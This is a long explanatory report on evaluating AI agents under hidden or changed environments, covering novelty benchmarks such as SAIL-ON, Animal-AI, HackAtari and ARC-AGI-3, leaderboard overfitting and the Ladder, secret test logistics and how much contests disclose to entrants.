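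Because one Monopoly player's loss is another's gain, a change can raise an agent's win rate by hurting its opponents more than it hurts the agent. The best competing score also rose after medium attribute novelties, from 63.6% to 68.5%, although the two figures may belong to different teams. This suggests that the changes handicapped the baseline agents, at least in part.

To separate the agent's adaptation from the effect of the change itself, evaluators could run a second copy of the agent that keeps its original values for rents and dice:

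Benefit of adapting = W(agent that updates, after the change) − W(frozen copy, after the change).

W is the win rate. If the frozen copy also won 94% of its games, the rise would be due to the change alone.

Some changes, like the two lime-green properties, don't need a reaction. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses tasks that an agent cannot solve by ignoring the change. The tasks are set in the video game Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at pigs. They combine eight novelties, one from each level of the SAIL-ON hierarchy, with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling. Each trial starts with normal tasks, followed by novel ones that require a different solution. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, since an agent only has to see that its old solution has stopped working. They tested 11 agents and a group of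 people. Some agents that did well on the normal tasks did significantly worse after the change, and the agents that adapted typically took longer than people.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

Organisers can also withhold the tasks. Entrants in the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics knew the simulator but not what their agents would have to do in it. The simulator is a three-dimensional arena in which researchers can place food, walls, ramps and other objects. As *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) explains, entrants trained their agents on tasks they had built themselves. The contest therefore tested how well entrants could guess what an agent might need, as well as their learning methods.

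The test had ten levels, each testing a different aspect of physical common sense. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) reports that every level had 30 tasks in three variants, or 900 tasks in total, and that developers could not see them before submitting. In the first level, agents had to reach food in a large arena. The sixth repeated tasks from the first five levels with different colours in the surroundings, and the seventh repeated them with periods when the agent could see nothing. Many of the tasks came from experiments with animals. Nematode worms can solve some of the easiest, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees have solved the hardest.

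*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) reports that partway through the competition, the leading agents scored around 40%, compared with nearly 100% for people. All four leaders used some form of reinforcement learning. They did best at finding their way around and choosing between rewards, and much worse at planning and keeping track of an object that had gone out of sight.

*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the outcome disappointing, since even the best agents did significantly worse than children except in food retrieval, internal modelling (the tasks with blackouts) and numerosity. The internal modelling result is surprising because the best agents had trouble with hidden objects. An agent already heading for food may reach it by continuing forward in the dark. Or the children may have found these tasks hard too, which would narrow the gap.

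The 59 children did only 40 of the 900 tasks, four from each level, so the comparison with them rests on much less evidence than all 900 would provide. An agent that solves half of the tasks at a level could easily solve one or three of the four by chance, so the overall difference is much more reliable than the list of exceptions.

A low score in this contest can also have several causes. The agent may have memorised its training tasks, its designer may never have thought to include anything like the test, or the agent may never have learned to plan. The organisers grouped tasks by ability, which makes the third explanation easier to check. Later researchers can test differently trained agents on the same tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) reports results on these tasks for newer agents, including Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings.

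### Familiar games made easier

If an agent understands a game, removing a danger from it shouldn't hurt the agent's performance. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested this with 50 variations on 16 classic Atari games. The games' source code isn't openly available, so they overwrote the memory cells that store the positions and colours of objects. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, setting ten cells to zero turns the cars black. In a variation of Pong called Lazy Enemy, the opponent's paddle stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

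They trained agents with PPO on the original games and tested them on the variations without further training. They also trained new agents on each variation and had at least three people practise the original game and then play both versions. The table shows six of their nine comparisons.

| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
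|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

Pong gives the clearest result. An agent trained with the lazy enemy won comfortably, so the changed game is no harder. The original agent lost badly because it had learned to follow the opponent's paddle, whose movements had always been a good clue to the ball's path during training. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had likewise relied on a pattern that held only in training.

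Unfamiliarity can't be the main cause of the zeros in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, because agents trained on the easier versions also scored zero. In the original Kangaroo, an agent can earn points by punching monkeys. Without monkeys, it has to travel a long way before it receives any reward, and may never get there by chance while learning. A game that is easier for a person can thus be harder for an algorithm that learns from reward. Delfosse and colleagues say that the original agents had never seen a reward for finishing the level. But they also state that agents trained on the variations consistently mastered the changes, which these zeros contradict.

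People's scores rose in every comparison except Boxing. Some gains were very large, as in Donkey Kong, but the rise in Pong was well within the variation between players. People had also had some practice by the time they played the changed games. In Pong, people and the agent scored about the same after the rules changed, so people's only advantage was that their scores had not fallen.

A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), tested more kinds of agent and focused on simplifications and on changes that shouldn't matter, such as new colours. It used 30 episodes per version and three training seeds, and reported interquartile means with 95% confidence intervals. Using simplifications strengthens the case for overfitting, because a drop in performance can't be explained by the game becoming harder for a competent player. The problem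 with Kangaroo remains, however, so each zero still needs to be compared with the result of an agent trained on the simplified game.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 gives agents no familiar version of a game to start from. Each game has its own rules, and the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. By the time the benchmark came out in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's official scores for language models come from the semi-private games.

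The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is:

min(1, (h / a)²).

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking does not lower the score, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs, not how much computation it uses.

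The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. In the first version, it scored 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

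ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another. With the second harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The human baseline in that comparison is the median player who completed the level. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to match. If the median player needs 40% more actions than the second-best, switching to the median roughly doubles a low score. That could affect comparisons between the spring models, but it can't explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

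### Two harnesses, two scores

The standard harness is the same for every provider's model and lets the model save notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness instead uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. The table shows the results for each reasoning setting.

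| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance, but the gap between the columns is far too large and consistent to be explained that way.

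The adapter's advantage does not come from knowledge of the games, unlike that of the hand-built harness, which scored 97.1% on one game and zero on another. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the developer reports the settings and the cost. The 99.9% is therefore good evidence that Astra, together with OpenAI's memory management, can learn unfamiliar rules in games of this sort.

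This result is weaker evidence about how the model would perform in other software. Astra lost more than a third of its score when it had to decide for itself what to write down. It may have worked out the rules but lost track of them, in which case the standard harness mostly measures memory. But choosing what to remember is also part of coping with an unfamiliar game, and an agent that forgets what a switch does will fail even if it once knew. Researchers could check in the replays how often Astra stated the right rule before getting stuck.

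The adapter arguably makes for a fairer comparison with human players, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. For comparing models with each other, the standard harness has the advantage of treating them all alike. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, but holds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could learn any skill a human can as efficiently, should manage with the standard harness.

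Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. With retained reasoning and condensed context, OpenAI measured 38.3% for Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Astra outscored Sol in both harnesses, but if the four scores are comparable, the change of harness accounts for about a third of the 92-point difference (31 to 37 points, depending on which change one counts first) and the newer model for the rest (55 to 62 points).

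Unseen games can also belong to a familiar genre, and models developed after March could have trained on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. ARC Prize notes that its own games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

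An ARC-AGI-3 agent also knows from the start that it doesn't know the rules. Unlike a Monopoly agent when the rents change in the fortieth game, it never has to give up a belief that used to be true. A high score therefore shows that an agent can learn new rules, but not that it can notice when old ones stop working. The organisers could test both by letting an agent finish several levels and then, without notice, changing a mechanism it had mastered.

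*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but only with a provider adapter, and that the team Tufa Labs had won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Both figures come from a small news site and need confirmation. Contest entrants may build systems specifically for the benchmark, so the 72.56% would reflect preparation for the format as well as learning in new games. The hidden games still limit what tuning can achieve. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in an earlier round found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

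## Keeping the test environment hidden

A changed map or rule is a good test only if designers could not practise on that change. Organisers who want to keep their levels secret have to run the agents themselves and limit what entrants learn from the results.

### From submission to final score

Most hidden tests follow the same steps:

1. The entrant packages the agent with all the software it needs, often in a container, a standard bundle that runs the same way on different computers.
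2. The organisers run it on their own machines without an internet connection. The agent receives observations and returns actions, but it can't open the simulator's files.
3. The organisers send back a score, and perhaps a short log.
4. After the deadline, they run the leading entries on levels that they have never used for scoring.

An agent with an internet connection could send its observations to its designers, and one with access to the simulator's files could look up where the goal is. Even an error message can reveal a level if the entrant's program writes it.

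Isolation also limits which systems can enter. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark, is a set of puzzles in which a program must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), each entry runs offline for at most 12 hours on four graphics processors. In that time, the paper's own model can generate about 62,000 tokens (pieces of words) per puzzle input. The rules allow two attempts at each input, but this is enough for only one long attempt.

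ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* also bans internet access, which excludes commercial models that run only on their developers' servers. Testing those models requires sending the games' contents to those servers, with a small risk of a leak. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize therefore uses 55 semi-private games for them and keeps another 55 for the competition.

### Trained agents and training code

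Entrants can submit either a trained agent or the code that trains one. Testing a trained agent takes little compute because it only has to play the levels. But its designers may have trained it for weeks on hardware that other teams can't afford, and if the levels have leaked, the agent may have memorised them.

The Procgen organisers ran teams' training code on private environments, which tests the learning method and gives every team the same computing power. They banned trained networks from submissions, and their system automatically removed large files. They told a participant on the competition's forum that entrants would receive the training logs. If the logs cover the private environments, they give teams another way to tune their code to those environments.

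This approach takes far more computation. Mohanty and colleagues report that the 4,805 submissions produced more than 172,000 saved networks, or about 36 each. To limit the computation, the organisers used four games in the first round and ten in the second, and ran all 20 only for the top ten teams. The two-hour training limit also put methods that learn slowly at a disadvantage.

### How scores leak the test

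A team can overfit to hidden levels without cheating or seeing them. Suppose it can't decide how far its robot should stay from obstacles, so it submits two versions and keeps the one with the higher score. If the hidden rooms have unusually wide gaps, the team will choose a larger distance than most rooms allow. After hundreds of such choices, the robot may suit those rooms much better than others.

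Chance alone can inflate the best score. Suppose entrants make 100 independent submissions, each truly able to solve 50% of levels, and the organisers score them all on the same 100 hidden levels. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. For k equally good submissions and n levels, the expected best score is approximately:

E[best] ≈ p + z_k × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Here p is the true success rate, and z_k is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, z_k is about 2.5, so the best score will be about 62% to 63%. On fresh levels, the winner should again solve about 50%, because it is no better than the others.

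| Submissions | 100 levels | 1,000 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 55.1% | 51.6% |

The effect is smaller when submissions tend to fail on the same levels, as versions of one agent often do.

Someone who deliberately exploits the feedback can inflate a score much further. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests where entrants submit a list of yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. With 100 lists and 100 questions, the combined list would score about 71% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new questions.

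A similar attack could work with agents if the test reuses the same levels. An agent could use its first camera image to choose one of two routes in each room, and its designers could then combine the choices from the submissions that scored well.

### Quotas and coarse scores

A submission quota, such as the air hockey contest's one run a day, limits how much each team can learn, but also gives honest teams fewer chances to find faults in their software. A quota doesn't remove luck across the field, because 100 teams with one submission each can produce the same 62% to 63% as one team with 100. Teams may also evade the quota by registering several accounts.

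Organisers can also round the scores. Kaggle, a large machine-learning contest platform, rounded them to five decimal places when Blum and Hardt examined it. They showed that the majority-vote attack still works with rounding errors of up to 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for a test with 4,000 answers and 10 points for one with 100 levels. Coarser rounding would hide most real improvements from entrants.

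### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy is to show a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. Let s be the new submission's score on the hidden test, b the score currently on display and η a fixed step:

- If s > b + η, the leaderboard shows s, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
- Otherwise, it continues to show b.

If the displayed score is 60% and rises in steps of 5 points, a submission that scores 67% raises it to 65%. A submission that scores 63% leaves it unchanged, and the team can't tell whether that submission scored 63% or 20%. The displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions the team makes, which limits what the team can learn about the test.

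Blum and Hardt define the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true score of the best submission so far. They prove that with a suitable step, the Ladder's error after k submissions is, with high probability, at most of the order of:

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack can produce an error that grows with √(k / n). A thousand times as many submissions would make that error about 32 times larger, while the Ladder's bound would grow only slightly.

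The guarantee is weak for small tests. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on the error for 100 submissions is about 45 percentage points with 100 levels and 11 points with 10,000. The actual error will often be smaller, but a lucky score can still appear on the leaderboard if it is high enough. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that a weakness in the Ladder causes severe overfitting when the test is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

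A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically, using the standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best. In the earlier comparison of agents B and C on 100 shared layouts, the step would be 3.3 points, so a team that replaced C with B would see its 5-point improvement.

Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the trial shows only that the Ladder need not disturb a ranking that was already reliable. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the proof and from a simulated attack, in which the Ladder's error stayed small while the ordinary leaderboard's grew quickly.

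### Separate final tests and new levels

Organisers can avoid much of the overfitting to the leaderboard by using one hidden test set for the running leaderboard and another for the final ranking. In a Kaggle contest about detecting the Higgs boson, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the team's best public scores to overfitting, because the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve those scores.

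ARC Prize uses 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for the running leaderboard and another 120 for the final. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries and that the winner scored 24.03% on the final set.

When teams choose agents by their public leaderboard scores, those scores tend to overstate the agents' ability. A separate final on new levels corrects this, but choosing the winner by its score in the final introduces the same bias again. If ten finalists can each solve half of all levels, the top score on 100 new levels will be about 58% on average, purely by chance. To get an unbiased estimate of the winner's ability, an organiser has to test the winner again on a third set of levels.

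Replacing levels regularly limits how many scores entrants can get on any one level. If a generator makes the levels, organisers only need new seeds. Handmade levels are much more expensive. ARC Prize, for example, had ten people try every ARC-AGI-3 game. Organisers also have to correct for any difference in difficulty between the old and new levels, for example by running older agents on both.

### How much overfitting occurs in practice

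In large contests, leaderboard overfitting is usually much smaller than the worst-case mathematics suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Any overfitting typically raised accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from ImageNet, a heavily reused set of labelled photographs. When researchers tested existing models on new photographs, the models' ranking stayed nearly the same.

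These findings are less reassuring for tests of agents, which often have 100 levels or fewer. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. Most of the large gaps they found came from contests with small test sets or with public and private data that differed in kind. One had only 90 public examples, and another drew about 4,000 examples from seven people. They don't count the small contests as examples of overfitting through feedback, since small samples also make scores noisy, but either problem makes it harder for an organiser to choose the right winner.

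*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) gives a less favourable figure. On average, a participant's public and private scores differed by about 5% to 10% of the range of public scores. This measure counts rises as well as falls, so it includes ordinary sampling error, as well as the effects of changes in the data. In a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because this improved their public scores. June sales then did not rise as usual, and some teams in the public top 100 dropped sharply.

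Evidence from ARC puzzles is hard to interpret for similar reasons. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds drops of 10% to 20% between public and private results, but only 13 of the 66 papers it surveyed reported both. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that scored 76.11% on the 120 public puzzles it was tuned on and 72.9% on the semi-private set, and presents the small drop as a sign of limited overfitting. But with 120 puzzles in each set, the difference has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the true drop could be zero or well over 10 points.

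### Reusing a secret test

A hidden test can become less secure when it is reused over several years. The first ARC benchmark used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles and warns that teams could work out features of the puzzles from how their scores changed.

Teams also learn from each other. The winner of the 2025 contest built on a winning entry from 2024. If the puzzles had stayed the same, the 2025 team would have inherited choices that the earlier team made based on its scores on those puzzles. ARC Prize had introduced new puzzles by then, which reduced this risk but meant the two years' scores were not directly comparable.

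Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes. Singh and Kanjilal found the faulty instructions in LIBERO-PRO because they could inspect its files. If the benchmark had been secret, other researchers might have kept treating the near-zero scores as evidence about the models. Outsiders also can't tell whether hidden levels are solvable, or whether the organisers have replaced some of them without announcing it.

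### Publishing the test and committing to it

Organisers can solve part of this problem by publishing the test after the contest, as the 2008 helicopter event's organisers did. Other researchers can then repeat the scoring and look for impossible levels. Future entrants can also train on the published test, so the next contest needs new levels.

Organizers can also prove that they did not change the test during the contest. Before entries open, they put the final levels and the scoring code in one file. They then publish the file's hash, a number computed with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. When they release the file after the contest, anyone can compute its hash and check that the numbers match. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

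The file should also contain a long random string. If it held only one of CoinRun's 4.3 billion seeds, an entrant could hash every possible seed and quickly find the right one.

A matching hash shows only that the file is unchanged. The levels may still be unfair or have been leaked, or the organisers may have reported false scores. Outsiders can check the scores if they also have the agents. The ARC Prize 2026 rules help by requiring entrants to publish their solutions before receiving official private scores.

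If a generator produces the final levels, organisers can publish the hash of its code in advance and take the seed from a public lottery drawn after the submission deadline. Nobody, including the organisers, can then know the levels before the draw.

### Shared and withheld data in AlpaSim

The 2026 AlpaSim challenge, which NVIDIA organises with the research group KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong, tests driving agents in a simulator built from recorded journeys. Each action affects what the agent sees next, so a small steering error can grow.

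According to KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), the organisers give teams 1,700 hours of driving data for training in one track and 120 hours in the other. Teams also get the simulator, example agents and smaller sets of scenes for their own tests. The organisers withhold thousands of test scenes, which KE:SAI says come from ten countries. They pay for the official runs, so smaller teams don't need the computing power for a large evaluation. An agent must fit within 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second.

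NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) limits each team to three official submissions a month across both tracks, including submissions whose evaluation fails. With so few attempts and so many scenes, luck should add little to a team's best score. For example, if a team submits six agents that each have a 50% chance of passing each of 2,000 independent scenes, the best score will be about 1.4 percentage points too high on average. Scenes from the same journey may resemble each other, which would increase this error.

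The challenge also shows why shared code is useful when the test data are secret. In October, the organisers corrected an error that had wrongly failed some runs for leaving a permitted corridor. They rescored the existing entries and kept the old standings available so that anyone could compare the rankings. An earlier version had left off-road checks switched off in the nuPlan track. Entrants can look for such faults in the public software. Of the 1,485 public nuPlan scenes, 10 had faulty routes, and the organisers say that this does not affect the private set, but outsiders have to trust them because they can't inspect those scenes.

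At least the top three teams in each track receive extra runs before the organisers choose the winners. NVIDIA says these runs are meant to reduce random variation, but does not say whether they use new scenes. If they don't, they won't correct for an agent that happens to suit the original scenes. Teams also can't easily measure how much their scores drop from public to private scenes, because local scores are not directly comparable with official ones, according to NVIDIA. The organisers could make this possible by publishing the example agents' scores on both sets, using the same scale.

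## What entrants are told: hidden changes and fair preparation

An organiser can keep every test environment secret and still tell entrants a lot about how it will differ from training. Before testing the room-crossing robot on a slippery floor, for example, the organiser could publish the exact friction, a range of possible values, or only a warning that something will be different. The disclosure level is how much entrants know about these differences.

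| Disclosure level | What entrants know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test known | The course or levels that the organisers will use for scoring | Qualifying course of the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge |
| Distribution known | The generator, but not which levels it will produce for the test | Public games in the 2020 Procgen competition |
| Kinds and ranges known | What will change and within what limits, but not the values | Energy mixes in the 2020 power-grid contest |
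| Sample environments only | Some examples, but not the distribution they came from | 2008 helicopter event |
| Kinds of change hidden | The normal environment, and that something in it may change | Monopoly in SAIL-ON |

Many contests fall between two of these. The BEHAVIOR Challenge tells entrants what will vary and provides practice instances, but doesn't give the ranges of variation. Its 2026 rules are also unclear about the size of the hidden set. The instance numbering reserves 20 instances of each task for the final, while the evaluation protocol mentions 10.

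Entrants can also use feedback to work out what an organiser has not announced. Air hockey entrants knew some of the kinds of change but not their settings, which teams such as Air-HocKIT then estimated from recordings.

The timing of disclosure also matters, because a team that learns the exact test two hours in advance can do much less to prepare than one that has known it for a year.

### A desert route revealed at the last moment

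The DARPA Grand Challenge, first held in March 2004, was a race for driverless vehicles through the desert. In an early version of its *Rules*, DARPA promised to give teams the route, as a list of waypoints, two hours before the start.

The organisers could not keep the possible routes secret. The *Public document archive* of Overbot, one of the entrants, lists January 2004 maps of the permitted routes and credits them to the US Bureau of Land Management. A notice from the Bureau says the final route would come from 17 it had analysed in an environmental assessment. If each was about as long as the final 142-mile route, a surveyor would have had at most about 2,400 miles to cover.

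Techdirt's *DARPA Grand Challenge Maps Revealed* (2004) reported that the maps angered some contestants, who thought rivals could simply program the candidate courses into their vehicles. A company was offering to record all the courses with lasers and cameras for any interested team. Techdirt says the routes became public for safety reasons and does not include a reply from DARPA.

Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team needed the maps less than most teams did. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* describes the team's own map of about 50,000 square miles around the race corridor. According to SpaceRef's *Space Imaging’s IKONOS Satellite Imagery Used by Red Team*, 20 route editors and supervisors spent thousands of hours on the map without knowing the exact course. Few small teams could have made a map on that scale, but some might have been able to study the 17 candidate routes.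 Publishing those routes therefore made the race a weaker test of driving on unfamiliar ground, but it may have narrowed the gap between large and small teams.

Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* describes a Red Team member collecting the route on a disc at 3:20 on the morning of the race, over an hour before the time given in the Bureau's notice. Fourteen route editors then used satellite images, aerial photographs and terrain models to set speeds and directions along the course for their vehicle, Sandstorm. No other robot carried such detailed instructions. Sandstorm went farther than any other vehicle but got stuck after less than 12 km, so the race ended too soon to show how much the instructions helped.

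DARPA guarded the route more carefully for the second race, in October 2005. DARPA (2006) confirms in a report to Congress that teams received the specific route only two hours before their scheduled start. The agency had closed the surrounding area to them on 29 July and told them the general location in August so that they could arrange travel.

These measures stopped teams from surveying the course but not from editing the route by hand. One person editing 132 miles of route in two hours has less than a minute per mile. Fourteen editors splitting the route, the number Red Team used in 2004, would have almost 13 minutes per mile. *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005) describes how Carnegie Mellon set speeds and detailed paths in advance for its two vehicles, which finished second and third. Stanford's vehicle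 won by about 11 minutes.

The result doesn't show how much the editing helped. Measuring that would have required running the same vehicle over the course again with only DARPA's original waypoints. Whether hand editing is a flaw in the test depends on the task. A military convoy may well have planners and satellite images, but a vehicle meant to go anywhere without advance notice can't rely on them. DARPA could have tested the vehicles without their route editors by releasing the route only at the starting line.

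### The case for hiding more

Once designers know which changes to expect, they can build an agent around them. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) describes doing this for the SpaceR team. He knew that the test would include disturbances, noisy observations and periods when the agent lost track of the puck, but he did not know the exact settings. His agent therefore received the puck's last ten positions but only the last two positions of each mallet. He left out the puck's measured velocity, partly because lost tracking would make it unreliable. He also added his own versions of the announced changes to the training.

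This was sensible engineering, since tracking can fail on a real table too. But a good result mainly shows how well an agent copes with changes its designer expected, and is much weaker evidence of how it copes with others. For example, the agents had not trained with the delay on the real air hockey table, and the organisers considered their safety layer essential to avoid damaging the robots.

Kejriwal and Thomas argue more generally for secrecy in SAIL-ON. Nobody can know every situation in advance, so an agent that has only practised a list of changes may fail when something else happens. They compare these unexpected changes to everyday surprises, like a car breaking down. The evaluators gave teams a sample novelty generator for their own tests but kept the one for the official evaluation secret.

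They also hid when the change would happen. Each trial was a series of games, perhaps 40, and the number of games before the change varied within a narrow range that the teams did not know. If the change had always come in the tenth game, an agent could have reported it on time without detecting it.

A secret set of changes still reflects its designers' choices. The SAIL-ON evaluators used a library of about 45 to 50 novelties for Monopoly. A good score across that library is evidence that an agent can adapt to the kinds of change these evaluators thought of, in a game it already knew, but weaker evidence that it can adapt to surprises in general.

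The evaluators also occasionally released small sets of novelties they had already used, so that teams could improve before the next evaluation, which drew on the remaining ones. Teams could learn from these releases what sort of change the evaluators tended to choose, so part of any later improvement may come from better guesses about the test.

### The case for telling entrants more

A designer who knows only that something will change can't tell whether to spend the next month on the robot's grip, its camera or its memory. The score then depends partly on whether the designer guesses what the organisers will change.

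Suppose there are ten plausible kinds of change. Each team has time to prepare for four, and its agent can handle only those. The organisers secretly test three. If two equally capable teams choose their four at random, each has a 1 in 6 chance of having prepared for none of the three, and the teams get different scores 63% of the time. If the organisers test all ten kinds, both agents handle four and the teams tie.

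A secret test therefore needs many kinds of change to rank entrants reliably. SAIL-ON's library of 45 to 50 novelties meets this need better than the three secret perturbations in Mouse vs. AI, although entrants in Mouse vs. AI knew that the changes would be visual. Telling entrants the kinds of change but not the values also removes much of the guesswork.

Experienced teams can usually guess hidden changes better. Liu and colleagues believe that knowledge of robotics gave the leading air hockey teams an advantage over machine-learning specialists who were new to the field. But Marot and colleagues report that in the power-grid contest, where the organizers disclosed more, Baidu and Huawei took the top two places in both tracks without experience in the power sector. They finished ahead of two teams with considerable expertise.

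Disclosure is only one possible reason for this difference. Controlling a fast robot arm may require more specialist knowledge than choosing actions in a grid simulator that checks them in advance. Baidu's team had also already won similar contests in 2018 and 2019, and it could train its agent on 500 processor cores. Telling entrants more about the test can reduce the advantage of knowing the field, but it does not give a small team more computing power.

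The grid organisers also helped entrants learn from each other by offering small prizes to teams that made their submissions public during the contest. The best public submission combined parts of earlier ones and narrowed the gap to the four leading teams.

Inexperienced entrants are at a particular disadvantage when they receive only one example. The air hockey organisers supplied a single baseline opponent. Orsula trained one agent against only this opponent, and another against both this opponent and a growing collection of its own earlier versions. The first beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, compared with 6.1 to 0.2 for the second. But the first lost by 14.3 goals to 0.7 when the two agents played each other, so an entrant who treated the baseline as representative of the opposition would have chosen the wrong agent.

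Entrants who know little about a test also find it hard to learn from failure. In the Obstacle Tower thread *Different results between training, debug and evaluation*, the team whose agent kept stopping on floor 5 asked for a video to see how it died. The suggestion that the agent had overfitted did not explain why it failed there. A recording of one failed episode might have helped the team find the fault, but it would also have revealed part of a hidden tower. The air hockey and power-grid contests gave entrants more detailed feedback.

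Organisers can also settle many questions before the test begins. The grid contest had a warm-up phase in which entrants could ask anything. The organisers changed the software in response and adjusted the difficulty of the validation scenarios before fixing the evaluation environment. Entrants and organisers exchanged more than 4,700 messages on the contest's forum. Only one of the 16 teams that answered a later survey found the contest difficult. However, 64 teams had competed, and Marot and colleagues acknowledge that teams that struggled were probably less likely to answer.

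### Unequal treatment and poor measurement

Techdirt's report on the desert race objects that some teams would gain an advantage by programming the candidate routes into their vehicles, and that the race would no longer test whether a vehicle could drive anywhere without warning. Giving every team the same survey of all 17 routes would have made the race fair, but it would still have been a poor test of driving on unfamiliar ground.

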